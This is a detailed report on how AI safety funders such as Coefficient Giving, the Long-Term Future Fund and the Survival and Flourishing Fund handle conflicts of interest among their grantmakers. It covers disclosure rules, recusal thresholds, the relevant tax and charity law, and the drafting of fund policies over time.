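# Conflict-of-interest disclosure and recusal policies at AI safety grantmakers

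## How AI safety grants are decided and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. AI companies and universities pay for some of it, but most of the independent work, done by nonprofits, small research groups and individuals, depends on grants from a few philanthropic funders. The people who choose those grants often know the applicants. A conflict of interest here is a private tie or interest that could bias a grant decision, or reasonably appear to. A grantmaker who honestly and correctly judges a former colleague's project to be the best application still has a conflict.

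### The funders and their donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety by a wide margin. Its money comes mostly from the Facebook fortune of one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It has spent about $7 billion across all causes since 2014, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its funding for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, puts the 2025 figure at $400 million, the sum of public grants from two Coefficient funds.

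The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) took donations from the public and made small grants, roughly $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals and new projects. EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses the LTFF, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. Coefficient committed ten times that amount in August 2026 alone. The LTFF is now winding down. Its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back, and they split the remaining $3.7 million or so. They are directing about three quarters to existing applications and similar projects, and the rest is seed money for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team.

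The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had one funder for its 2025 round, the investor and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The round produced $34.33 million in recommended grants, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. SFF expects a total of $20 million to $40 million for 2026, but that includes rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so the AI safety figure is lower.

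Some other funders give more than SFF. The bulletin's best guesses for 2026 include $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises rich donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Manifund is small, at about $6 million, and makes many of its grants through regrantors, who get a budget from a funder and grant it at their own discretion.

Who can object to a bad grant depends partly on whose money it is. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn can question their own advisers. Someone who gave the LTFF $200 could stop giving, but had little information beyond what the fund published. Some donors were another step removed because they gave to an intermediary that passed the money on, as Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) describes.

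### From application to payment

Coefficient's staff find most grants through their own research, often before anyone has applied. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by one of its grantmakers, describes the most active form of this, in which staff spot a gap in the field, headhunt a founder to fill it and help that person get started. Someone the grantmaker has never heard of is at a disadvantage in this process, and there is no rejected application as evidence of it.

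Then one member of staff, the grant investigator, looks into the project. In an older account of its process, Open Philanthropy said this took six to nine months or more for large or complicated grants and a week or less for some others, including grants to organisations that staff already knew well. If the investigator finds the case strong, they write it up and ask for conditional approval. Otherwise, it seems, they don't ask. So one person can end an application at this stage, and could do so out of a grudge or rivalry without anyone else seeing the file. Such a conflict is harder to catch than the favouritism people tend to associate with conflicts of interest.

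Under that older system, senior leadership discussed the write-up with the investigator before approving it. Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes an exception for "discretionary" grants, up to 10% of a programme officer's grantmaking, which went through a much shorter approval process. Coefficient has since shortened the normal process too. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the primary investigator. In one case, staff approved $10 million towards an AI safety institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation.

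Coefficient's reason is that AI is moving quickly and slow grantmaking has downsides too, which is reasonable. But two people provide a weak check if the second relies on the first one's account of the applicant. Each grantmaker also handles very large sums. According to the recruiting post, a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and two grantmakers, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott, recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical research nonprofit.

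The steps after conditional approval are mostly administrative. A grants team collects details and checks for legal restrictions, and Coefficient Giving then formally recommends the grant to the body that will pay it. The company that employs most of Coefficient Giving's staff generally doesn't pay grants.

SFF spreads the decision over more people, though not evenly. An application goes first to "Speculators", individuals whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks and who may stay anonymous. A Speculator who likes a project can approve an early grant, and that approval guarantees the project a place in the next round. Over 95% of the applications that past rounds evaluated had one, so one Speculator's yes is close to being the entry ticket. (A recommender, as SFF calls the people who evaluate applications in a round, can also add a project directly, but rarely does.)

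In the round, each recommender enters how much good an extra dollar would do at each project. Tallinn enters how far to defer to each recommender, and can adjust the final amounts. Under this method, called the S-process, each recommender's valuations direct a separate share of the money, so a project can get funded with a few keen supporters and no majority. In 2025 The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, got a recommendation of $336,000 that came entirely from the three recommenders in one track of the round, with nothing from the other nine.

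Regranting can leave a grant decision to one person. Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), the launch post for a new platform built on the S-process, offers funders "direct grantors" who can spend a budget immediately and unilaterally. The funder chooses whether to review each grant by hand, have the platform's staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out as fast as possible.

### What counts as a conflict

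A decision-maker is anyone whose judgement affects a grant, whatever their job title. A decision-maker who is assessing her brother's application has an actual conflict. If her brother runs a research group that hasn't applied but may well do so, the conflict is potential. If the applicant is her brother's business partner, whom she has never met, she may have no bias, but an outsider could reasonably suspect some, so the conflict is perceived. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers all three. The boundaries between them are blurry but matter little, because in each case someone has to learn of the tie before anyone can act on it.

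Some personal ties are easier to define and report than others. Family ties are the easiest to list because people know who their siblings are, and the answer rarely changes. Romantic ties are private and change often, so asking people to report them is a real burden, and it's unclear how long a former partner should count. Housemates may not be close, but they share a lease, so one has a financial stake in whether the other can pay the rent. Friendship is the vaguest category because there is no agreed point at which someone who attends the same conferences becomes a friend, or a friend becomes a close one.

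Employment ties include past employers, former colleagues, mentors, and jobs a decision-maker hopes to get. A seat on an applicant's board is a different kind of tie, because board members have a duty of loyalty to the organisation beyond any loyalty they feel. Someone who holds positions at both the funder and the grantee has a dual role. Financial ties include salaries, shares and gifts, and at Coefficient they also include bets on prediction markets.

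These ties overlap. A housemate may also be a former colleague and a friend, and a policy that covers only the strongest tie will not account for their combined effect.

### Why the ties are so common here

AI safety grantmaking is a small field. The bulletin lists about 70 full-time AI safety staff at Coefficient, 13 at Longview, eight at SFF, and one or two at most other grantmakers.

Some of the closeness between grantmakers and applicants is also deliberate. The LTFF relied on part-time managers who spent most of their working lives running organisations, doing research or working on policy, on the theory that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of their own. People who do the work know who else does it well, but they also have colleagues, rivals and friends among the applicants, and it's hard to see how a fund could get that knowledge without those ties.

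Social ties can also create conflicts of interest. Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement about using money and careers to do the most good, and in hubs such as Berkeley and Oxford, people often live with or date others in the field.

People also move between organizations. TNW reports that the OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient, though to lead work on disease prevention rather than safety. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, advises its successor. Coefficient is encouraging staff at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, to leave and start safety projects that it might fund. A grantmaker's former colleague can therefore become an applicant and later a funder.

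When the LTFF closed, it planned to send much of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka, an LTFF fund manager, had just started. Moskovitz and Tallinn also helped fund the platform's first round, which Lightcone Commons has since decided. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the platform, is a grantee as well, and SFF recommended $1.3 million for it in 2025. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid any perception of a conflict. One commenter on the closing announcement approved of the waiver but thought fees were the lesser problem. The commenter expected that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the people awarding the money, and considered this inevitable and OK as long as people recognise it.

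### The legal minimum

The strictest US rules apply to private foundations, which are charities usually funded by one family or company. Section 4941 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes "self-dealing", meaning almost any sale, loan, lease or transfer of assets between a foundation and its insiders, even at a fair price. The main exception is reasonable pay for necessary services. The insider owes 10% of the amount for each year the deal stands, and 200% if they fail to undo it. Insiders are the large donors, the foundation's managers, their spouses, ancestors and descendants, and companies they control. An employee who has the final say over a grant counts as a manager for that grant.

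Public charities, which have broader support, face a looser test under section 4958. It taxes insiders who take more out of the charity than they give it in value. For a grant where the decision-maker does count as an insider, the two taxes apply like this:

| Who gets the grant | Private foundation | Public charity |
|---|---|---|
| The insider's spouse, parent or child | Taxed | Taxed above fair value |
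| The insider's brother or sister | Not taxed | Taxed above fair value |
| An unmarried partner, housemate or friend | Not taxed | Not taxed |
| A former colleague or mentor | Not taxed | Not taxed |
| A charity on whose board the insider sits | Generally not taxed | Generally not taxed |
| A company in which the insider holds over 35% of the votes | Taxed | Taxed above fair value |

A grant in one of the "not taxed" rows can still break the rules if the insider gains from it, for example if the money pays off the insider's debt. The one rule that comes close to everyday AI safety grantmaking is also about personal gain. A private foundation that gives individuals money for travel or study needs advance approval of its selection procedure, and under Treasury regulations the selectors should not be in a position to benefit privately from picking one candidate over another.

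The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, includes a sample conflict of interest policy in its instructions for Form 1023, the application for charitable status. Under the sample, a director or senior officer with a financial interest in a transaction discloses it, may make a presentation, and then leaves the room while the others discuss and vote. This is a fairly full form of recusal, or stepping aside from a decision. But the sample covers only financial interests, whether through business, investment or family, and charities don't have to adopt it. Larger charities state on their annual return whether they have a written policy, under a heading that says the tax code doesn't require one.

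In England and Wales, a charity's trustees must act only in its best interests. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities there, recognizes conflicts of interest that arise from a trustee's loyalties as well as their finances, so a friendship can count. A trustee who stands to benefit needs legal authority for the benefit and should stay out of the decision. A trustee with only a conflict of loyalty should declare it, and the other trustees then decide whether that person may stay, speak or vote. Employees and volunteers who pick grants must follow whatever rules the trustees set for them.

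For example, these rules would not forbid a fund manager in either country who is not a trustee or director from backing a $40,000 research grant for a housemate, as long as the research serves a charitable purpose and none of the money goes back to the manager. The fund decides whether the manager has to tell a colleague, leave the discussion or inform donors.

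## Internal disclosure and case-by-case remedies at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving lets its staff work on grants to people they know, as long as they tell colleagues about the relationship. Its legal team then works out what the staff member should do. This sometimes means recusal, but the public summary of the policy names no kind of relationship that automatically requires it. The organisation already worked this way as Open Philanthropy, and it explained why at some length in 2016.

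### The case for accepting conflicts

Open Philanthropy explained this in an April 2016 essay on "hits-based giving" by Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation at the time. The essay starts from expected value, the size of a possible result multiplied by its probability. By that measure, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky suspected that philanthropy works like venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. One of his examples is Katharine McCormick, who paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to consider projects with a more than 90% chance of failing.

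A funder who thinks this way should be suspicious of any rule that would get in the way of the biggest successes, even if the rule works well elsewhere. Karnofsky put several respectable rules in this category, including requiring strong evidence, deferring to experts, and giving "extremely high weight" to avoiding conflicts of interest.

Hits-based giving can lead to conflicts of interest because a funder looking for neglected ideas will often disagree with most of the world, and the people it finds most helpful will tend to be the few who agree with it. Open Philanthropy also hired specialists for their strong connections, so some of them were friends with many of the best potential advisers and grantees. Karnofsky used himself as an example. His interest in effective altruism had led him to befriend and live with people who had similar interests, and their opinions were among those he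 valued most. He would have lost their ideas if he had barred them from advising him or seeking money. If one grant in 50 does half of a funder's good, and a friend of the staff runs that project, a ban on funding friends would halve the funder's impact, even when the other 49 grantees are strangers.

Karnofsky accepted that it is sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it, and that this greatly raises the risk of bias. The essay lists five precautions. Staff should always tell approvers about relevant connections and look hard for opposing views. Key staff should try to understand the important issues themselves instead of relying on friends, ask how their relationships might be distorting their view, and get input from colleagues who have no such ties. Even with these precautions, Karnofsky expected that many friends would strongly support some grants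 that few outsiders cared about, and he wanted Open Philanthropy to be able to make them.

This is a serious argument against banning friends from applying or giving advice, but recusal doesn't exclude anyone, because the grantmaker just hands the friend's application to a colleague. Another part of the essay works better as an objection to recusal, though Karnofsky didn't make that connection. He thought that compromise between many people rarely produces extraordinary bets, and that the person who knows most about a cause should largely determine its grants. If that person is recused, someone who knows less has to decide.

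Low odds of success also make favouritism hard to spot. Suppose an investigator gives a stranger's project a 5% chance of success and a friend's equally good project 10%. The friend's project then appears to have twice the expected value. Both will probably fail, and the results won't reveal that one estimate was too high. A hits-based funder can't rely on the outcomes of individual grants to expose bias, so it has a greater need than most funders for checks that work before the money goes out.

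Forecast records could help a little. According to Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, investigators now forecast their grants' odds of success and track the results. With enough grants, someone could compare the forecasts and results for friends' projects with those for the rest, but Coefficient hasn't said whether anyone does. This newer explainer, which Klemin announced in Coefficient's newsletter around the time of the name change, draws on the 2016 essay but leaves out the passage on conflicts and friendships. It's much shorter, so the omission may not reflect a change of mind. Staff still aim to build "high-trust relationships" with the best-informed people in their fields.

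### The end of routine public disclosure

When the hits-based giving essay came out, Open Philanthropy also disclosed relationships in its grant write-ups. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that it generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed publicly elsewhere or that were important for understanding the grant, including the one in the write-up of its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy also edited the essay and added a footnote noting the edit. Naik's page about his dealings with the organisation, *Open Philanthropy Project*, lists a Facebook post about the change, dated 30 August 2017.

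Open Philanthropy had already become less open in other ways. *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* says that detailed write-ups stopped being the default in September 2016. Time was probably one reason. *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* reports that its author spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts that still gave only a broad outline of the organisation's thinking. That is a good reason to write less about each grant, but it hardly applies to a sentence saying that the investigator and the grantee are friends.

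Open Philanthropy gave different reasons for the August 2017 decision: its view of what was important to share had changed, and it felt that some disclosures intruded needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept the option of publishing a relationship when doing so would help others learn from its work and give better. Publishing a relationship also lets outsiders check whether Open Philanthropy was impartial, but Open Philanthropy didn't list that as a reason.

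The same page contains the organisation's shortest defence of its approach, which is that ruling out grants with a personal connection would mean missing "some of our best chances at impact". This repeats the essay's argument and, like it, applies only to a ban on such grants, since a funder can require recusal without ruling any out. The claim is plausible given how Open Philanthropy chose its staff, but readers have to take it on trust because the page has no example of a grant that a stricter rule would have prevented.

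### How a tie leads to a remedy

According to the disclosure page, before any grant goes ahead, approvers consider the ties an investigator has disclosed. The page has little else on what happens after a disclosure. The fuller procedure is in the organisation's separate conflict of interest policy, and Coefficient Giving publishes a summary of that policy.

Everyone who investigates or recommends grants has to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict, even before there is an application. The list should cover family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, professional mentors and mentees, and anyone who supports the investigator financially, with a catch-all for other interests. Coefficient doesn't name housemates or former colleagues, so investigators have to decide whether to list them under the catch-all.

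Disclosing relationships in advance makes sense because an investigator who lists her close friends before she knows which of them will seek funding has less reason to leave one out. But she only has to list ties that could overlap with her grantmaking, so the list may miss a friend who works in biology this year and starts an AI safety group next year.

Investigators must update the list at least once a year, and Coefficient encourages them to do it whenever a new conflict arises. Annual updates are slow compared with the pace of the grants, one of which took three days from proposal to approval. Another rule partly fills this gap by requiring staff to report a potential conflict as soon as they can reasonably foresee it. Coefficient promises never to hold over-reporting against anyone, but it may treat failure to report as a performance issue. These incentives encourage disclosure, though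 they have little force if nobody would ever discover an unreported conflict. Somebody would often discover it in a small community where colleagues know each other's friends.

The legal team then reviews the disclosures, consulting leadership and sometimes the investigator, and recommends a remedy. The mildest is to tell the grant's other approvers about the conflict. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer evaluate the grant. The strongest is for the investigator to withdraw from the investigation. It isn't clear from the summary whether an investigator who withdraws may still answer a colleague's questions about the applicant, which could matter a lot if the colleague knows little about the field.

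Giving lawyers this job has advantages. They probably don't share the investigator's friends, and they are less likely to care which research agenda wins. They can also compare cases from across the organisation and treat similar ones alike. But they depend heavily on the investigator's own account of how close a friendship is, and the summary describes no separate procedure for conflicts among the leaders whom the lawyers consult.

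Three factors determine the remedy:

- how intense the conflict is
- whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available
- how great the risk is of bias, poor judgement or apparent unfairness

The list includes the availability of another reviewer because recusing the only person who understands a proposal may leave nobody able to judge it. This factor is unrelated to the investigator's bias, so the same friendship could lead to recusal in a well-staffed area but only a note to the approver in a thinly staffed one. People are also most likely to know each other in small, specialised fields, so the remedy may be weakest where conflicts are most common.

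Coefficient's growth should have made this less of a problem in AI safety, since it can presumably find a substitute more often than Open Philanthropy could in 2016. If so, recusals for the same kinds of ties should be more common now, but Coefficient doesn't publish figures that could confirm this.

Whatever the remedy, investigators are responsible for making sure, at the start of every investigation or renewal, that their manager and any other approvers know about the conflict and the steps it requires. Including renewals is useful because a grantmaker and a grantee who started as strangers may be friends two years later. The policy's weakness is that it relies on the person with the conflict to describe it. An investigator can describe a close friend as someone they know from conferences, and an approver will then probably read the write-up less sceptically than if they knew about the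 friendship.

In 2016, every recommendation needed sign-off from both Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, so the same two people could compare all the conflicts that staff reported. Even then, Karnofsky planned to scrutinise staff less as they earned trust. A typical grant now needs one active sign-off besides the investigator's, so perhaps only one person assesses a disclosure, and that person may have seen few other disclosures.

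The procedure gives little protection to applications that an investigator drops early, because there is no approver to inform of a conflict. The catch-all could cover a rivalry, but most of the relationships Coefficient names would make an investigator too generous.

### Gifts, outside pay and investments

The rules on gifts and pay apply to all staff, whether or not they make grants. Coefficient Giving recommends that staff refuse gifts from grantees, potential grantees and contractors when refusing is socially acceptable. When it isn't, Coefficient Giving requires them to disclose any gift worth more than $50 and encourages them to share gifts such as fruit baskets.

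The rule on outside pay is stricter. Staff need advance approval for any payment from another person or organisation, including wages, contractor fees and speaking fees, even if the rate is normal and they think the offer has nothing to do with their job. This is a sensible way to guard against grantees paying grantmakers the normal rate for unnecessary talks. Offers of free event tickets or travel go to the legal team, which may ask the staff member to decline and have Coefficient pay instead.

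Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list that Coefficient maintains, or trade on important nonpublic information. The policy covers individual shares, bets on prediction markets and impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit for a project's good results. It exempts index funds and mutual funds. The public summary doesn't name the restricted companies or include a rule that staff must sell restricted shares they already own, though investigators would have to include relevant holdings in their lists of interests.

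### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's summary from August 2025 and Coefficient's from June 2026 share most of their text. The newer one still refers once to the "OP team". The table compares both with the older page on relationship disclosure.

| | Relationship disclosure page | 2025 summary | 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedies | Approvers consider the tie | Telling approvers, independent review or recusal | Same as 2025 |
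| Legal team's role | Not covered | Prepares a "material conflicts" list with required steps | Recommends measures |
| Examples of conflicts | None | Six | None |
| Staff on nonprofit boards | Not covered | No specific rule | Coefficient generally discourages it |
| Gifts from the funder to others | Not covered | Operations team approves them | No specific rule |
| Publishing relationships | Not by default | Not covered | Not covered |

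The examples in the 2025 text made the policy easier to apply. They included a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, and buying the office's holiday gifts from a company that a staff member's spouse owns. The most useful example concerned grants to friends and romantic partners, because it counted staff as conflicted whether they investigated the grant, supervised the investigator or initiated the payment.

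Without that example, it's less clear how the policy treats people later in the approval process. People who investigate or recommend grants have to keep a list of their ties. A manager who only approves grants may not have to, although the general duty to report conflicts still applies. When a grant needs just one approver, that person's friendships matter about as much as the investigator's.

The loss of the "material conflicts" list could be more significant, or it could mean nothing. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's lawyers prepared a list that required investigators to take certain steps. In the 2026 version, Coefficient Giving's lawyers recommend measures, which sounds weaker, although the same paragraph later describes the steps as required. The wording on gifts also softened, from refusal as the default to refusal as the recommended approach. Both documents summarise a longer internal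 policy, and the simplest explanation is that someone shortened the summary. The edits alone can't establish that the internal rules became looser.

The passage on boards is a clearer change. Coefficient now generally discourages board service, especially at grantees and potential grantees, though it still allows it under certain conditions not specified in the summary. Besides their duty of loyalty, board members often owe the organisation confidentiality, which can conflict with the duties of someone who recommends grants to it. For example, a grantmaker who learns in a board meeting that a charity is about to lose its director may have to keep this confidential, even though a funder would want to know.

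As alternatives, Coefficient suggests sharing detailed feedback or becoming a board observer, who normally attends meetings without a vote or a director's legal duties. The observer role addresses the legal conflict better than the personal one, because someone who attends a grantee's meetings for two years will probably come to like the people there and want the organisation to do well.

### What outsiders can no longer count

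Before August 2017, an outsider could count the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's write-ups. On 12 August, a GitHub user, riceissa (2017), compiled a table of 202 grants with a column marking which ones had a disclosure. Of these, 26 did, or about 13%.

Disclosures were much more common among AI grants. Of the 11 grants that riceissa classed as "AI risk", six had a disclosure, against six of more than 60 in criminal justice reform and four of more than 40 in animal welfare. The six AI grants with disclosures made up 83% of the money in that category. Most of that was the OpenAI grant, but the figure is still 46% without it.

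The table has no definition of "disclosed", which presumably refers to relationships that Open Philanthropy mentioned in its write-ups. Eleven grants is a small sample, and the AI staff may have been more willing to report minor ties. A disclosure also isn't evidence that a grant was bad. Still, the pattern fits Karnofsky's account of a funder whose staff were close to the people they funded.

Nobody outside Coefficient can repeat the exercise for recent grants, because outsiders can't learn which ones involved a conflict or what remedy the lawyers chose. A rejected applicant can't find out whether a competitor's close friend handled the application. In 2025 alone, Coefficient spent about eight times the total for all 11 AI grants in the table on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

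Coefficient also hasn't published how often investigators step aside. Its public summary is consistent with its lawyers recusing people from every grant to a close friend, or never having recused anyone. Privacy is a reason not to name the people involved, but Coefficient could publish a yearly count of conflicts and recusals without naming anyone. Before August 2017, a write-up with no disclosure was some evidence that the investigator had no close tie to the grantee, but readers can't infer anything from a missing disclosure in later write-ups.

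## Public disclosure and later default recusal at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund was still publishing its managers' conflicts of interest in 2019, two years after Open Philanthropy generally stopped. A policy that one manager drafted in 2020 would have continued this practice, letting most managers with a tie to an applicant vote as long as the fund disclosed the tie publicly. By January 2022, EA Funds had an interim policy under which managers with a conflict recused themselves by default and the fund didn't have to publish the conflict.

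Both approaches had to suit a committee of part-time managers who knew many of the applicants, while most of the donors whose money they were spending did not.

### The spreadsheet and the veto

A fund manager described the fund's practice in a 2019 forum comment. The fund kept a spreadsheet of applications in which managers entered their votes and suggested amounts. A manager with a possible conflict explained it in a comment on the applicant's row, and the other managers then decided whether that person should withdraw from the vote. Managers could also leave a comment if they suspected that a colleague had a conflict, which is an advantage over a system that relies on people to report their own conflicts.

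The fund had no precise definition of a conflict, but its response depended on the manager's relationship with the applicant. If they had worked together, the fund usually just noted this internally and in the published write-up. If they lived together, the fund was wary of relying on that manager's opinion and usually looked for outside feedback. The manager who described the practice expected that a manager would withdraw from a vote on a current or former romantic partner's application, but didn't think this had ever come up.

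Until then, the group had always agreed with the conflicted manager's own view about whether to withdraw, perhaps because managers judged their own conflicts well. Their colleagues had therefore never made anyone withdraw who didn't already think they should.

The veto was a stronger check because any manager could block any grant. The manager who described the practice was confident that the fund wouldn't approve a grant if one colleague thought another had a strong conflict and there was no independent evidence for the project. But a manager with a grudge could also block an application alone. The fund treated personal animosity as a potential conflict, though it usually left this out of the write-ups.

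Timing was another limitation. In one case, a manager met and started dating a potential grantee after the votes were final. The manager who described the practice didn't think the relationship had influenced the decision. But a fund that checks for conflicts only when it votes can miss one that arises later, before it pays the grant or considers a renewal.

### Conflicts in the payout reports

The fund explained its grants in public payout reports. If a conflicted manager's vote had mattered to the decision, the write-up described the conflict. Sometimes a manager with less of a conflict added a second write-up, as with one grant where the manager who made the main case had some degree of conflict in his relationship to the grantee. A second write-up is more useful to a donor than disclosure alone, because the donor can compare the two and see whether the case for the grant depends on the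 more conflicted manager's account.

It isn't always obvious whose vote mattered, though. A manager who persuades three colleagues to support a friend's project has greatly influenced the decision, even if the grant would then pass without that manager's vote.

The disclosures also covered only managers, although the fund relied on other people's opinions too. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the fund justified one grant to an AI strategy researcher partly on the grounds that "multiple people we trust recommended that we fund him". It didn't name these people or say how they knew him. There's no reason to think this grant was improper, but the fund relied mainly on outside referees when a manager had a conflict, and those referees could just as easily be friends of the applicant.

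### The 2020 draft, tie by tie

*Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020), posted on 5 February 2020, contained a first draft of a formal policy. Habryka had written it with the other fund managers and some staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and wasn't very attached to any of it.

The draft had three levels of response to a conflict: telling the other managers, publishing the conflict alongside the grant, and recusal, which meant only that the manager didn't vote. In principle, a conflict could also stop the fund from making the grant at all. Habryka expected a significant fraction of grants to go to people or organisations that the managers had a past relationship with, so he wanted few ties to require recusal. To compensate, the fund would be very open about the ties that didn't.

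Only three ties were enough for recusal:

- a current romantic or sexual relationship with the applicant
- such a relationship that ended less than a year ago
- a close family relationship

For a second group of ties, a manager could choose whether to vote, but one who voted for a successful applicant would have to accept that the fund would publish the tie. The group included housemates, substantial romantic or sexual relationships that had ended more than a year earlier, and metamours (the partners of one's partner). It also included cases where a manager's partner or very close friend worked for the applicant or received money from them. Under the suggested test, a relationship was "substantial" if it involved more than three dates or lasted longer than two weeks.

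The next category, which called for disclosure but not recusal, covered close friends, collaborators on a significant project, and applicants whom the manager was also assessing for an unrelated job or grant. The draft doesn't specify whether this disclosure had to be public, but Habryka's replies to comments suggest that it did. He planned to disclose close friendships for a while, then let donors judge whether the conflicts had led to bad grants. Managers didn't have to disclose ordinary friendships, though the draft encouraged them to when these seemed relevant.

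Habryka also put numbers on the vaguest terms. A close friend was someone the manager had spent about four hours a month with over the past year, one-on-one or in a small group. A project was significant if it had at least $10,000 at stake or took more than 50 hours. A weekly one-hour lunch is therefore enough to make someone a close friend. Managers can check this on a calendar instead of judging how they feel about the person. The test works less well for an old friend who has moved abroad, since the two may talk only twice a year and still be very loyal to each other.

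The housemate rule did not at first specify a household size. Habryka had lived in houses with 18 or more people and barely knew some of them, so in *Request for Feedback* he considered a cutoff of around seven residents. All these cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, since a manager must step aside if a relationship ended 11 months ago but may vote if it ended 13 months ago. But colleagues can enforce clear cutoffs more easily than a rule that depends on how the manager describes the relationship.

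An addendum listed further, non-binding reasons to consider disclosure. Some would make a manager too generous, such as owing the applicant a major favour, having been through an intense retreat together, or finding the applicant unusually hard to turn down. The list also included an applicant's dire financial situation, which gave the manager more power over them, and several reasons for hostility, including past arguments, opposing politics, and competition between the applicant's organisation and one the manager cared about.

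However, the hostile ties would rarely have become public, because the fund didn't publish rejections or applicants' names. Habryka also didn't plan to write conflict statements for rejected applicants, and acknowledged that this left "a significant number of decisions without accountability".

### The case for letting managers vote in public

Habryka argued that recusal can hide a manager's influence without removing it. Often only one or two managers knew enough about a project to assess it, and the whole committee couldn't realistically spend more than an hour on each grant. If the best-informed manager stepped aside, the others might have to take that person's word that the grant was good, so their votes would mostly reflect their trust in a conflicted colleague. Donors would see a grant approved by managers with no ties to the applicant, even though a manager with such ties had in effect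 made the decision.

Under the draft, the same manager would vote openly, and donors would learn about the tie. They could then read the write-up more sceptically, ask questions or stop giving. This suits a fund that relies on many small donors.

The fund also had safeguards besides disclosure. As Habryka described the fund's working method in early 2020, managers were hesitant to recuse themselves, but put more effort into a grant if all its strong supporters had a potential weak conflict. They then looked for more references and other outside evidence, and usually still counted the conflicted votes. Habryka considered a formal rule that gave those votes less weight, but worried that the fund would have to rewrite it every time it changed its voting method.

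The draft also offered some privacy. Recusals were generally secret, so a manager who had dated an applicant two years earlier could keep the relationship from being published by not voting. Grantees saw the write-ups before the fund published them, and Habryka suggested that they could object then and ask for different wording or a new vote without the manager. This gives grantees some control over information that is also about them, but a grantee who needs the money may not want to reopen a decision in their favor.

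If everyone followed these rules, a write-up with no disclosure meant that no manager who voted had a tie that the fund had to publish.

Forum users disagreed about the draft, with several thinking it too lax and others objecting to the publication of past relationships.

### A manager's own organisation

Habryka's draft supplemented a broader CEA policy on jobs and money. Habryka quoted the main parts of that policy in a comment on 10 February 2020, when the policy was still an unapproved draft with some incomplete sentences.

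Under it, a manager's "own organization" was any organisation that the manager:

- worked or volunteered for
- had worked for in the past 12 months
- reasonably expected to work for in the foreseeable future
- served as a board member or in a similar advisory role
- had a substantial financial interest in

An organisation that employed the manager's close relative or intimate partner also counted.

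Managers couldn't propose a grant to their own organisation. If a colleague proposed one, they couldn't take part in the decision or argue for the grant. They could provide relevant information neutrally, typically by answering questions. This was stricter than the supplement, under which managers who had to recuse themselves from voting could apparently still argue for the grant.

There was an exception for managers who argued against a grant to their own organisation. This makes sense for current employees, who have little to gain from false criticism and may know about problems that outsiders don't. But under the 12-month rule, an organisation that a manager left eight months ago after a dispute still counts as their own, so the exception would let a resentful former employee help reject its grant.

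The two drafts also conflict over partners. Suppose a manager's girlfriend works for a research group that applies for funding. The CEA policy would count the group as the manager's own organisation and require recusal, but the supplement would let the manager vote if the fund published the relationship. Presumably the stricter rule applied, since Habryka described the supplement as an addition to the CEA policy. A final version would have needed to state which rule applied.

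### Default recusal in the interim policy

The interim policy is easy to misdate because it appears in a comment under an older post. *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas_ and SamDeere, 2021) announced on 23 March 2021 that a committee had chosen new managers, and mentioned that some committee members had recused themselves under "our conflict of interest policy". A forum user, ofer, asked whether that policy was public. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds at the time, replied that he hoped to publish it within weeks. After ofer asked again in January 2022, Vollmer posted what he called the current beta version of the internal policy on the 13th of that month.

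The policy begins with two competing principles. Managers should avoid actual and perceived conflicts of interest because these can impair decisions and permanently damage donors' trust. They should also make sure all relevant information still reaches the people making the decision.

The policy covers any relationship that could seriously bias a manager's judgement or look as if it could. Its examples are romantic or sexual relationships, close friendships, close work relationships and living together. Managers report their potential conflicts to the fund's chair, and the chair reports theirs to the executive director of EA Funds. Managers don't have to specify the type of relationship, though the policy suggests that a rough indication of the conflict's seriousness can be useful.

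By default, the manager then stays out of both the discussion and the vote. They also give up access to the document where colleagues evaluate the grant, without reading it first, so that the others can speak freely. For an unusually serious conflict, such as one involving a partner or best friend, the others vote in that document instead of in the fund's usual database. This presumably keeps the recused manager from seeing how each colleague voted.

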